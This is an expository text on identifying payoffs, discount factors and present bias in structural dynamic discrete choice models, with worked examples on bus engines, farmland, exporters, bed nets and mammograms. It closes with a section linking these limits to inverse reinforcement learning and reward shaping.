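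The six fixed parts, one for each combination of action and history, remain unidentified because the data supply only three differences. Scott completed the model by setting the fixed part of not planting to zero for every history.

### Land prices in place of zeros

Kalouptsidi and colleagues replaced the three zeros with land resale prices. They assume that in a market with many similar buyers, a field sells for the value V of its state. Once V is known, the choice probabilities give the flow payoffs of both actions. They designed the estimation so that the prices do nothing else, and θ is the same in both versions. These are the average fixed parts in dollars per acre:

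| Action and history | Not planting set to 0 | With resale prices |
|---|---|---|
| Plant, crops last year | −722 | −1,229 |
| Plant, one year out | −2,584 | −1,119 |
| Plant, two or more years out | −5,071 | −4,530 |
| Do not plant, crops last year | 0 | −2,380 |
| Do not plant, one year out | 0 | 470 |
| Do not plant, two or more years out | 0 | −455 |

The columns look very different but explain the same planting decisions at a discount factor of 0.95. For example, consider a field that had crops last year. In the first column, planting it forever costs $722 a year, or about $14,440 in present value, and never planting it again costs nothing. In the second column, planting it forever costs about $24,580 in present value. Never planting it again costs $2,380 now, brings in $470 next year and costs $455 in every later year, for a present value of about $10,140. In both columns, planting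 forever costs about $14,440 more than never planting again.

The land prices support the second column, because a joint test rejected the first column's assumption that all three payoffs of not planting are zero. The first column's estimates are also hard to believe, because they imply that planting is $1,862 more expensive after a single year's rest. In most counties, owners are less likely to plant after a year out than straight after a crop. If the payoff of not planting is always zero, only a higher cost of planting can explain this. In the estimates that use resale prices, planting is slightly cheaper after a year's rest, but owners often don't plant because another year out is also attractive.

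The rejection depends on land prices measuring V. In support of this, Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that the fields sold were similar to other fields and that sales did not tend to change how owners used the land. But if buyers also paid for the chance to build houses one day, the prices would include a value that the model leaves out.

### Crop returns and a fertiliser tax

Kalouptsidi and colleagues used both versions to predict the long-run amount of cropland if crop returns were permanently 10% higher. This prediction matters for farm subsidies and biofuel mandates. Both versions give an elasticity of 0.57, so cropland would increase by about 5.7%.

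The agreement follows from part (i) of their Proposition 8. The data identify θ, and the researchers observe returns in dollars, so a 10% rise in returns adds a known amount to the payoff of planting. The effect of adding a known amount does not depend on the reference payoff.

The versions disagree about a policy that resembles a fertiliser tax. Resting a field for a year lets soil nutrients recover, so the owner needs less fertiliser afterwards. Kalouptsidi and colleagues measure this benefit by how much cheaper planting is after a year out than straight after a crop. They then raise the cost of replanting by 10% of the benefit. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign, but their explanation and results match this description.)

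| | Not planting set to 0 | With resale prices |
|---|---|---|
| Average benefit of a year's rest, per acre | −$1,862 | $110 |
| Average change in the cost of replanting | −$186 | $11 |
| Long-run elasticity with respect to crop returns | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long-run change in cropland after the tax | +32% | −16% |

With the zeros imposed, the benefit is negative, so the intended tax becomes a subsidy and cropland expands. By part (ii) of Proposition 8, this prediction is not identified, because the policy changes one fixed part of the payoff by a share of other fixed parts.

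The resale version gets the direction right, but its 16% figure may be unreliable. An average tax of $11 an acre seems small for so large an effect, although the tax may vary greatly between types of field. The benefit of $110 is also the difference between two imprecise estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the payoff of planting after a year out runs from −$4,020 to −$284.

A tax of a stated amount, say $20 an acre, would avoid the problem, because θ converts it into a known change in payoff.

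Part (iv) of Proposition 8 covers changes in how market conditions evolve, such as more volatile crop prices. The effect of these changes is identified, as it was for fluctuating demand in the entry example, because market conditions enter only the return part of the payoff. Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that most published simulations of this type use a parametric model like the one for farmland. The predictions from these simulations are identified if the assumed form is correct.

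### Linear payoffs and the discount factor

So far the discount factor, β, has been held fixed. *Joint analysis of the discount factor and payoff parameters* (Komarova, Sanches and colleagues, 2018) shows that the data can generally identify β if payoffs are linear in a limited number of unknown parameters. For each trial value of β, the analyst finds the parameters that best fit the observed choices. The remaining error depends only on β, so the analyst can search over that one number for the value that makes the error zero.

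In the three-state engine example, suppose that the manager replaces 10% of new engines, 20% of middle-aged ones and 30% of old ones, and that replacing always has the same payoff. By the earlier formulas, the monthly payoff of keeping an engine falls by 0.81 − 0.41β between new and middle-aged, and by 0.54 between middle-aged and old. If running costs rise in a straight line with age, these two amounts are equal and β is 0.67. The straight-line assumption identifies β because the data contain three log odds and the line has only two parameters, which leaves one equation for β.

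The calculated β is sensitive to the assumption that cost rises in a straight line. If the second rise in cost is actually 0.1 larger than the first, β is 0.92. Rust's test for myopia had the same weakness.

Komarova and colleagues show that β does not depend on how the analyst normalises the payoffs, for example by setting scrap values to zero. They also show that some costs do not depend on β. For example, one hotel chain may already be in a town while another is just outside it. If both operate this year, they face the same future, and the same is true if neither operates. The difference between their log odds of operating is therefore the entry cost minus the scrap value, whatever weight they put on later years.

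They applied their method to the US cement industry, where firms decide whether to enter and how much capacity to have. The estimated discount factor was within the range researchers usually assume. The estimated costs of entry and operation were generally higher after the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, in line with earlier work on the same data. These results are sensible, but they do not test the linear form, which economic theory rarely implies.

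### What rising payoffs imply about patience

Theory more often supports weaker claims, such as that a firm's payoff does not fall when its market becomes more profitable. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) uses such claims to limit the possible values of β without choosing a formula for payoffs.

Return to the engine manager who replaces 10%, 20% and 50% of new, middle-aged and old engines, and keep the payoff of replacing constant. The payoff of keeping a new engine exceeds that of keeping a middle-aged one by

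0.81 − 0.92β

An exclusion restriction would set this difference to zero, which gives β = 0.89. Suppose instead that the analyst assumes only that an engine does not become cheaper to run as it ages. The difference must then be zero or more, so β can be at most 0.89. If garage staff add that the monthly cost rises by no more than 0.3 between new and middle-aged engines, β must also be at least 0.56. Rust argued similarly when he dismissed myopia because it implied implausible running costs.

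In general, the payoffs that fit the data change with β in a more complicated way, because the value of each state also depends on β. Hao and colleagues show that restrictions on payoffs become polynomial equations or inequalities in β. An equation has at most as many solutions as there are states, unless it holds for every β. An inequality usually leaves one or more intervals of possible β values. Their method does not require a normalised reference action. Once there are enough equations to determine the payoffs at each β, every further equation restricts β.

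Such equations could come from assuming homogeneity (for instance, that costs double when all input prices double) or that two variables do not interact. In markets with several firms, the analyst can assume that a firm's profit depends on its rivals' actions this year but not on their actions last year. If the analyst also assumes that it does not matter which rival does what, the two assumptions together can identify each firm's discount factor even if scrap values are unknown.

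Hao and colleagues applied the method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Farmers there differ in how strictly they rotate crops, so the model allows for several unobserved types, each with its own payoffs and discount factor. One type rotates only partly and plants corn after corn about 40% of the time. If these farmers' payoffs are assumed not to fall as market profitability rises, the identified set for β is 0.681 to 0.848. With any β outside this range, the payoffs needed to explain their choices would fall at some point as profitability rose.

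If each period is a year, the range corresponds to interest rates between 18% and 47%. It excludes myopia, the 0.95 that fits the land-use estimates, and the values of 0.9 to 0.99 that most studies assume. As with the Flemish households, a low β need not mean impatience, because a tenant who thought the lease might end would also put less weight on next year's soil condition.

### Ranges of predictions

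As with β, analysts can report every prediction that the data and some modest assumptions allow. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, compute the lowest and highest values of an outcome, such as a firm's average value, over all payoffs consistent with the data and those assumptions. They solve two optimisation problems to do this, without picking one set of payoffs.

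They illustrate this with a firm that enters and leaves a market where demand is either low or high. Its variable profit is 2 when demand is low and 4 when demand is high. Its fixed cost is 0.5, its entry cost is 5, its scrap value is 4.5 and its discount factor β is 0.9. The government pays 20% of the entry cost. The analyst knows the variable profits and β but not the fixed cost, entry cost or scrap value. In the true model, the subsidy reduces the share of time that the firm is active by 6.4 percentage points, because it encourages exit as well as entry. The table shows what the analyst can conclude with each added assumption.

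| Assumptions | Change in time active, percentage points | Change in the firm's value |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out pays zero, and entry and fixed costs are not negative | −12.4 to 0 | 0 to 1.82 |
| Also: profit is no lower when demand is high, and entry costs at least one year's profit but no more than the expected profit from staying forever | −12.4 to −3.4 | 0.45 to 1.82 |
| Also: scrap value is the same at low and high demand | −12.4 to −4.2 | 0.64 to 1.82 |

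The results in the first row don't show whether the subsidy has any effect. Those in the second row show the direction of the effect, mostly because of the assumption that entry costs at least a year's profit. That assumption also rules out the usual normalisation, a scrap value of zero, which would imply an entry cost of only 0.5, much less than a year's profit.

The further assumptions in the table don't change the other end of the range. In this example, the entry cost and scrap value can rise together without changing behaviour if the fixed cost falls by a tenth as much. All three sets of assumptions allow an entry cost of 10, at which the fixed cost is zero and a 20% subsidy is worth 2 instead of the true 1. Evidence that the fixed cost is at least 0.25 would help more than another assumption about scrap values, because it would limit the entry cost to at most 7.5 when the scrap value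 is constant.

These ranges also depend on the distribution of the taste shocks. For models with two actions, Norets and Tang (2014) worked out which payoffs and predictions remain possible without assuming a known distribution. A later extension to more actions requires too much computation to be practical.

The bus manager's predicted response to a surprise one-month subsidy can depend heavily on the assumed distribution of the shocks. In the two-state engine example, a subsidy of 1 raises the replacement rate for old engines from 50% to 73.1% if the difference between the shocks follows a logistic curve, and to 70.9% if it follows a normal curve with the same spread. But the replacement records do not show how often the manager came within 1 unit of replacing an old engine that he kept. If the analyst fixes only the spread of the shocks and leaves their distribution otherwise free, he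 could have been that close in nearly all the months when he kept an old engine or in almost none, so the new rate could be anywhere between 50% and 100%.

### Subsidies for Colombian exporters

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also keep the shock distribution fixed when they turn to real data. They revisit the export study by Das, Roberts and Tybout, which compared three kinds of subsidy. The data cover 64 Colombian producers of knitted fabric from 1981 to 1991. Each year a firm decides whether to export, and the share that exported rose from 12% to 18% over the period. The government could pay firms 2% of their export revenue, 25% of the cost of starting to export or 28% of the yearly fixed cost of exporting. The subsidies are judged by the long-run gain in export revenue per peso of subsidy.

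Das and colleagues set the scrap value to zero and assumed that entry and fixed costs do not change with the exchange rate or foreign demand. They concluded that revenue subsidies give the highest return and entry subsidies the lowest.

The estimated return on the revenue subsidy is 15.13 pesos of exports per peso spent, with a 90% confidence interval of 13.54 to 18.02. This estimate doesn't need the extra assumptions about costs, because the researchers observe export revenue and so the subsidy adds a known amount to payoffs, just as higher crop returns did for field owners. The other two returns are not identified, because both the firms' response and the government's spending depend on a percentage of an unobserved cost.

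Kalouptsidi and colleagues find the same ranking under weaker assumptions, so it does not require a scrap value of zero, only one that is the same in all market conditions. That is still a substantive assumption, because many exporters stop only temporarily and may bear the cost of idle or ageing equipment in the meantime. If those costs vary with the exchange rate or foreign demand, entry subsidies could give the highest return of the three.

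## Mammograms, bed nets and discounting that is not exponential

All the methods so far assume exponential discounting, in which the chooser discounts each further period by the same factor β. Such a chooser never puts off a planned task merely because the time to do it has come, though people often do. For example, a family may hang an insecticide-treated bed net and plan to re-treat it when the insecticide wears off, but then put it off because the money and trouble seem too much. An exponential model can explain this only if the family never cared much about next season's malaria or if something changed in the meantime.

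### Plans that change

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds a present-bias factor, γ, which is above 0 and at most 1. The chooser multiplies everything later than now by γ, on top of the usual discounting, so a payoff n periods away counts for γβⁿ. If γ is 1, discounting is exponential again. (Most papers on the subject write β for the present-bias factor and δ for the standard discount factor. Here β keeps its earlier meaning.)

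Suppose that re-treating a net costs 6 in period 2 and gives protection worth 10 in period 3, and that a household has β = 0.9 and γ = 0.6. In period 1, both the cost and the protection are in the future, and the household values re-treatment at

0.6 × 0.9 × (−6) + 0.6 × 0.81 × 10 = 1.62

It therefore wants to re-treat. In period 2, the cost is immediate, but γ still shrinks the protection:

−6 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = −0.6

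The household now prefers not to, although it has learned nothing new. An exponential discounter's preference would not reverse, because moving from period 1 to period 2 raises the present values of the cost and the protection by the same factor.

The household's choice in period 1 may depend on whether it anticipates this. Let γ̂ be the present-bias factor the household expects to have in future. A sophisticated household knows its own bias, so γ̂ = γ. A naive household expects to have no bias, so γ̂ = 1, and a partly naive one has γ̂ between γ and 1. The analyst now has three unknowns, β, γ and γ̂, instead of just β.

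A survey question and a choice of contracts can help tell these households apart. Suppose a seller asks each household in period 1 whether it expects to re-treat. The seller also offers, for a fee of 1, a contract that obliges the household to re-treat and pay the usual cost in period 2.

| Household | β | γ | γ̂ | Expects to re-treat | Re-treats if free to choose | Buys the binding contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
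| Patient | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impatient | 0.54 | 1 | 1 | No | No | No |
| Naive | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Partly naive | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes | No | No |
| Sophisticated | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No | No | Yes |

Only the sophisticated household buys the contract, because it values re-treatment at 1.62 and knows that it won't re-treat without the contract. The naive household won't pay for something it expects to do anyway. In period 2 the last four households behave identically, so an analyst with only the re-treatment records could not tell them apart. Even with the extra information, the naive and partly naive households give the same answers, because any γ̂ above two-thirds would lead to the same wrong prediction.

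Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2019) studied present bias in the demand for insecticide-treated nets in India. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, they proved that a three-period model can identify the time preferences of even partly naive choosers under particular exclusion restrictions.

### What three periods of choices reveal

Without a survey or a special contract, the analyst must rely on ordinary choices and exclusion restrictions. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov) works out what these can identify when choosers are sophisticated. With data on only the last two periods, choices can identify the product γβ but not γ and β separately. Data from a third period can, in principle, separate them.

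In an example with invented numbers, a clinic offers a check-up in each of three periods to patients in good or poor health. For a patient in good health, a check-up raises the chance of good health next period from 40% to 90%. For a patient in poor health, the chance is 30% with or without a check-up. Skipping the check-up always has a flow payoff of zero. The exclusion restriction is that, in periods 1 and 2, a check-up has the same flow payoff in good and poor health.

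Period 3 is the last. If 80% of patients in good health and 20% of those in poor health have the check-up in that period, then starting it in good health is worth ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than starting it in poor health. In period 2, the log odds of a check-up should therefore differ between good and poor health by γβ × 0.5 × 1.39, or 0.69γβ. If the period 2 check-up rates are 59.2% in good health and 50% in poor health, the log odds differ by 0.37 and γβ is 0.54.

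A patient in period 1 regards both later periods as the future, so γ shrinks them equally, and the weight on period 3 relative to period 2 is β alone. The patient in period 2 will use γβ for the same comparison. Choices in period 1 therefore depend on β separately. These are the predicted check-up rates in good health (in poor health, the rate is 50% in both periods):

| Patient | β | γ | γ̂ | Period 2 | Period 1 |
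|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.54 | 1 | 1 | 59.2% | 51.9% |
| Sophisticated | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 59.2% | 53.2% |
| Naive | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 59.2% | 53.3% |

In period 2, about 110 patients in good health would be enough to distinguish a rate of 59.2% from the myopic rate of 50%. In period 1, distinguishing the exponential patient from the sophisticated one would take about 5,400 patients, even if the analyst knew everything else exactly. Distinguishing the sophisticated patient from the naive one would take nearly four million, because the future check-ups that a naive patient wrongly predicts are mostly close decisions, where being wrong changes the value of good health very little.

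Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov had the same difficulty in simulations of a three-period model. They could estimate the product of the two discount factors precisely, but not each factor separately, because the two enter the equations almost interchangeably. They also proved that two exclusion restrictions usually leave a finite number of possible pairs of values for the factors. With an infinite horizon, the number of pairs is at most the square of the number of states.

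They also applied the approach to household purchases of margarine. The exclusion restriction is that a rival brand's price does not affect a household's payoff today from buying a given brand. The price does affect the expected future payoff, because it helps to predict later prices and today's purchase affects later brand loyalty. The model has 120 states and 3,400 usable pairs of states, but they say the present-bias factor and the discount factor were still hard to separate. The public version omits the estimates. Daljord, who computed them, died in 2020, and his co-authors could not get access to the data. An earlier estimate from the same data, which assumed exponential discounting, put the weekly discount factor at 0.41, so a payoff four weeks away counts for 3% of its value.

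They suggest looking for preference reversals more directly. In Thaler's (1981) example, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Even this test requires an assumption about payoffs, since someone who happens to be hungry today could make both choices without present bias.

### The mammography theorem

*Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2015) extends Hotz and Miller's method to people who may be present-biased and naive about their bias. To assess how much present bias and naivety matter, it applies the method to women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram, which has immediate drawbacks and mostly delayed benefits.

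Their identification strategy divides the observed state into two parts. One may affect the flow payoff of a mammogram, and the other affects only what happens later. How long a woman's parents lived might belong in the second part if it predicts her health but does not change her flow payoff from a mammogram.

Fang and Wang claimed that enough restrictions of this type identify the whole model "generically", meaning for almost all data sets that the model could generate. Their argument starts by counting equations and unknowns. If the choice is whether to have a mammogram and skipping it has a payoff of zero, each state gives one equation, from its log odds, and one unknown payoff. β, γ and γ̂ are three further unknowns. Four exclusion restrictions add four equations, which leaves one more equation than unknowns.

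*A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) showed that the conclusion does not follow. The comment appeared in 2020 in the *International Economic Review*, which had published the original article.

Fang and Wang's proof uses the transversality theorem from differential topology. The theorem implies that if a system has more equations than unknowns and meets a regularity condition, it has no solution for almost every conceivable data set. Fang and Wang reasoned that the true values must solve the system because the model generated the data, and so they must be the only solution.

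The theorem holds for "almost every" data set, which allows exceptions as long as they take up no volume in the space of conceivable data sets, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. Every data set that the model can generate is one of these exceptions, so the theorem doesn't establish how many solutions such a data set has.

Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with two simple models. In the first, one unknown, a, produces two observations, both equal to a. There are two equations and one unknown, and almost no pair of numbers fits, because most pairs are unequal. If both observations are 5, then a is 5, so the model is identified. In the second, two unknowns produce three observations, each equal to their sum. There is again one more equation than there are unknowns, and almost no data fit. But if all three observations are 5, the unknowns could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 4, and there is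 no way to tell from the data which pair is correct. Fang and Wang's argument applies equally to both models, even though only the first is identified.

This resembles the problem in the clinic example, where restrictions on period 2 alone identify only the product of γ and β. More restrictions of this kind add equations but do not separate γ from β.

Abbring and Daljord call the theorem void rather than false, because it is formally a statement about an empty set. They add that the proof never checks the regularity condition, but that the argument would fail even if it did. In a later paper with Iskhakov, they say that Fang and Wang's model may still be identified, so the mammography estimates could be right. But no one has proved that other values of β, γ and γ̂ would not explain the same mammograms. Abbring and Daljord list nine papers that had cited Fang and Wang on identification.

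### When past choices change the available options

All these approaches restrict payoffs across states. In their Centre for Economic Policy Research discussion paper, *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Schiraldi and Levy (2020) instead use changes in the available actions. They begin with exponential discounting.

Suppose a screening programme guarantees a woman a mammogram appointment each year unless she missed the previous two years, in which case she has a 50% chance of getting one. Among women with an appointment this year, those who went last year can skip it and still be certain of an appointment next year, while those who missed last year would have only a 50% chance if they skipped again. If going now has the same flow payoff for both groups, a myopic woman goes equally often whether or not she went last year, but a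 forward-looking woman goes more often after a missed year.

Say that 60% go after a missed year and 50% after a mammogram. The log odds differ by 0.41. For a woman who misses this year, having the option of a mammogram next year is worth −ln 0.40 = 0.92, the usual correction for the reference action. Missing a second year in a row halves her chance of having this option, which costs 0.46 next year. Therefore

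β = 0.41/0.46 = 0.89

The calculation does not use the payoff of skipping, so that payoff need not be set to zero. But the availability rule must take at least two years of choices into account. If availability depended only on this year's choice, skipping would have the same consequences for both groups. Schiraldi and Levy prove that any behaviour could then come from a myopic chooser.

An advantage of this method is that researchers can often observe which options were available. But Schiraldi and Levy acknowledge that it is also a form of exclusion restriction, because last year's choice must not change this year's payoff in any unknown way. If a missed year makes the next mammogram worth 0.2 more, perhaps because the woman has started to worry, β falls to about 0.45.

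Schiraldi and Levy also claim that varying availability identifies every flow payoff apart from one constant. This would solve the problem of the reference action altogether, but the two patient bus managers are a counterexample. Suppose the workshop sometimes closes, so that the manager has to keep the engine, and the chance of closure depends on the last two months' decisions.

With an old engine, the manager with the trade-in is better off than the other by 1, whether he replaces it or keeps it. With a new engine, the two are equally well off. Closing the workshop therefore costs both managers the same, and they still make identical choices. The proof assumes that a second history supplies enough independent equations to recover the payoffs. A second history doesn't do so in this example, because keeping or replacing an engine has the same effect on its condition after any history. The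 result for β is unaffected.

For present-biased choosers, Schiraldi and Levy cover only the sophisticated case, and the requirements are much stronger. There must be at least four actions, including one that commits the chooser permanently from the next period and another that does so only from a later date. The set of available actions must depend on at least two past choices to identify γβ, and on at least three to separate γ from β.

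These requirements show why a commitment contract like the one in the bed net example is weaker evidence than it looks. Schiraldi and Levy cite Carrera and colleagues (2019), who pointed out that taste shocks also affect the choice of a contract. A patient household might sign up because it liked the seller, and a sophisticated one might refuse because it was short of cash that day. Most field experiments make a single offer in a single period, so they cannot separate such shocks from present bias.

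### One discount factor for a present-biased chooser

Most researchers still estimate a single discount factor. If the chooser is really present-biased, the result depends on the delay involved. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.6, these are the constant factors per period that would give a delayed payoff the same weight:

| Delay in periods | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent constant factor | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

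Studies of next week's phone calls and of 20 years of solar payments could therefore produce very different discount factors for the same person. Neither estimate would describe how that person discounts in general, so it would be risky to use one to predict choices over a different delay.

An analyst with several exclusion restrictions can sometimes detect the problem. If the analyst assumes that the sophisticated clinic patient discounts exponentially, the comparison in period 2 gives a β of 0.54 and the comparison in period 1 gives 0.81. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov interpret such a conflict as a preference reversal. But a false exclusion restriction, or chance in a sample of ordinary size, could also produce the conflict.

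The distinction matters most for judging whether a policy helps people. The impatient household (β = 0.54) and the sophisticated one (β = 0.9, γ = 0.6) both leave their nets untreated. But in period 1 the impatient household values future re-treatment at −0.32, so requiring it to re-treat would make it worse off by its own reckoning. The sophisticated household values future re-treatment at 1.62 and would pay for such a requirement.

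## Inverse reinforcement learning and the same limits for artificial agents

Computer scientists use the term "inverse reinforcement learning" for inferring payoffs from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives the flow payoff of each action in each state. An algorithm then finds, largely by trial and error, a policy that collects as much discounted reward as possible. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it is a table of choice probabilities. In the inverse problem, the policy is given and the reward function has to be inferred.

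Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the aims of the two fields in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists mostly want to predict how people will respond to new conditions, while computer scientists mostly want a reward function for training machines, because nobody knows how to write one down for a task like scrambling an egg. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fit a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

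### Zero rewards and reward shaping

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Their agents have no taste shocks and always take the best action. If the reward depends only on the state, the chosen action must lead to a future at least as good as any other action does:

Σ_x′ Q_chosen(x′ | x) V(x′) ≥ Σ_x′ Q_a(x′ | x) V(x′)

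If the reward is zero everywhere, V is also zero everywhere, so both sides of the test are zero and every policy passes. Ng and Russell addressed this by choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives the programmer a usable reward, but no evidence that the agent was trained on it.

Taste shocks rule out the zero reward unless the agent chooses evenly among all its actions. They do not rule out a family of rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell had described in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add

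βΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from state x to state x′. This is reward shaping, and Φ is the shaping potential. The agent receives a bonus for arriving in a state and pays a charge for leaving it one period later. After discounting, the bonus and the charge cancel. Only the charge for the starting state remains, and no action can change that, so the optimal policy stays the same.

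The trade-in payment for old bus engines is an example. If Φ is 0 for a new engine and −1 for an old one, and β is 0.9, the payoff from replacing an old engine rises by 0 + 1 = 1, the payoff from keeping an old one rises by −0.9 + 1 = 0.1, and the payoff from keeping a new one falls by 0.9. These changes equal the differences between the two patient managers' payoffs.

Ng, Harada and Russell's result holds for any transition probabilities, but it requires the shaping payments to depend on the state the agent actually reaches. In the engine example, the payments are instead averaged over the original transition probabilities and built into each action's payoff. The better lubricant changed the transitions but not these payoffs, so the payments no longer canceled and the two managers behaved differently.

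### Any value function gives a reward that fits

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) found all the rewards that fit an agent with logit choice probabilities. They assume the agent receives a bonus for choosing unpredictably, equal to a constant λ times the entropy of its choice probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. The best policy then follows the logit formula, which computer scientists call softmax.

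Economists explain the same formula by taste shocks. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) notes that the two accounts lead to identical inferred rewards. The rest is a matter of notation:

| | Econometrics | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flow payoff or reward | u_a(x) | f(s, a) |
| Discount factor | β | γ |
| Transition probability | Q_a(x′ \| x) | T(s′ \| s, a) |
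| Choice probability | p_a(x) | π(a \| s) |
| Value of a state | V(x) | v(s) |
| Scale of the randomness | 1 | λ |

With λ at 1, the log of a choice probability equals the value of the action minus the value of the state:

ln p_a(x) = u_a(x) + β Σ_x′ Q_a(x′ | x) V(x′) − V(x)

Moving the payoff to one side gives

u_a(x) = ln p_a(x) − β Σ_x′ Q_a(x′ | x) V(x′) + V(x)

Cao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that V can be any function. For any values the analyst assigns to the states, this formula gives exactly one reward that produces both the observed policy and those values.

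To check this, we can add the discounted future value back to the payoff, which gives ln p_a(x) + V(x) as the total value of action a. In the logit model, the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its action values. Here that sum is exp(V(x)) times the sum of the choice probabilities. The probabilities sum to 1, so the logarithm is V(x). V therefore satisfies the Bellman equation. Because that equation has only one solution, V is the agent's value function, and the agent chooses each action a with probability p_a(x).

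This is the econometric theorem from the bus engine example. Writing the formula for the reference action J and solving for V(x) gives

V(x) = u_J(x) − ln p_J(x) + β Σ_x′ Q_J(x′ | x) V(x′)

which was the first step of the recipe for payoffs. Subtracting the formula for J from the formula for a gives

u_a(x) = u_J(x) + ln p_a(x) − ln p_J(x) − β Σ_x′ [Q_a(x′ | x) − Q_J(x′ | x)] V(x′)

which was the second. Econometricians choose the reference payoffs and calculate V, while Cao and colleagues choose V and calculate the reference payoffs. Both have one free number per state. For the two-state engine, choosing 23.03 for a new engine and 21.42 for an old one gives the manager without a trade-in. Raising the second number to 22.42 gives the manager with one.

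The simplest choice is to set the value of every state to zero, which makes the reward ln p_a(x). Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits any policy perfectly but only restates it. It is also a case of Manski's myopic match. Every state has the same value, so an agent with this reward has no reason to think ahead, whatever its discount factor. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a myopic agent.

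The inferred payoffs also depend on the type of randomness assumed. Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, applies the logit formula to action values that ignore the agent's own future randomness. In the engine example, with β at 0.9 and a payoff of zero for replacing, it gives payoffs from keeping of 4.17 for a new engine and 1.98 for an old one, instead of 3.65 and 1.45. An analyst who knows how a program turns values into actions can tell which model applies, which is an advantage over studying people.

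### Training the engine agent again with a lower discount factor

Whether the ambiguity does harm depends on what the reward is for. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish imitation from learning someone's preferences. The learned reward need not match the true one for imitation, as long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour, but it should match as closely as possible when the aim is to learn preferences.

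Predicting behaviour in new conditions also needs more than a good imitation. Suppose the bus company gives Zurcher's job to a software agent. Its developer trains it at β = 0.9, and it replaces 10% of new engines and 50% of old ones. An analyst fits a reward to this policy and predicts what the agent would do if the developer trained it again with the same reward but a β of 0.5. Here are the predictions from three rewards that fit:

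| Fitted reward | Payoff of replacing (new, old) | Payoff of keeping (new, old) | New engines replaced at β = 0.5 | Old engines replaced at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade-in | 0, 0 | 3.65, 1.45 | 6.0% | 36.7% |
| Trade-in of 1 | 0, 1 | 2.75, 1.55 | 8.3% | 44.9% |
| Log choice probabilities | −2.30, −0.69 | −0.11, −0.69 | 10.0% | 50.0% |

Reward shaping explains the gap between the first two rows. The shaping payments for the trade-in were built with a discount factor of 0.9, so at 0.5 the bonus for arriving in a state and the charge for leaving it don't cancel, which leaves a net payment of 0.4Φ. Since Φ is −1 for an old engine, this is a cost of 0.4 every time the agent starts a month with an old engine. The agent with the trade-in therefore behaves as the agent without it would if charged a fee of 0.4 for keeping an engine.

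If the analyst places no limits on the reference payoffs, the predicted replacement rate for old engines can be anything between 0 and 100%. It approaches 100% as the assumed trade-in payment grows, and 0% as the assumed disposal charge for old engines grows.

### Two discount factors or two environments

The agent's actual behaviour after the second training run would show which reward is right. Cao and colleagues propose this remedy and prove that two policies for the same reward, trained with different known discount factors or transition probabilities, usually identify the reward up to a constant.

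In the engine example, let k be the extra payoff from replacing an old engine instead of a new one. Let L be the logarithm of the replacement rate for old engines divided by the rate for new ones, and let R be the log odds of keeping an old engine. By the recipe, V(new) − V(old) = L − k, so

R = [u_keep(old) − u_replace(old)] − β(L − k)

The bracket is the same in both training runs. Subtracting one run's equation from the other's removes it and leaves

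k = (0.9L₁ − 0.5L₂ + R₁ − R₂) / (0.9 − 0.5)

In the first run, L₁ is 1.6094 and R₁ is 0. If the agent replaces 44.9% of old engines and 8.3% of new ones in the second run, L₂ is 1.6878 and R₂ is 0.2046. Therefore

k = (1.4485 − 0.8439 − 0.2046) / 0.4 = 1

With rates of 36.7% and 6.0%, the same calculation gives k = 0. Knowing k determines all four payoffs, up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

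Cao and colleagues tested the remedy on a simulated problem with ten states, five actions and randomly generated rewards. They gave the fitting program the agent's exact policy at β = 0.95 and ran it from six random starting points. Each run found a reward that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. When they added the agent's policy at β = 0.25, the program recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before.

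The two discount factors should be far apart, because the formula for k divides by the difference between them. If the second run used 0.85 instead of 0.5, the agent would replace 48.5% of old engines without the trade-in and 49.4% with it. The analyst would need to observe about 11,000 decisions about old engines to distinguish these two rates, whereas about 140 would be enough at β = 0.5.

A change in transition probabilities can serve the same purpose. The managers with and without the trade-in respond differently to the better lubricant, so the analyst could infer from the observed replacement rate which reward was correct. The lubricant's effect is informative because it was not identified in advance.

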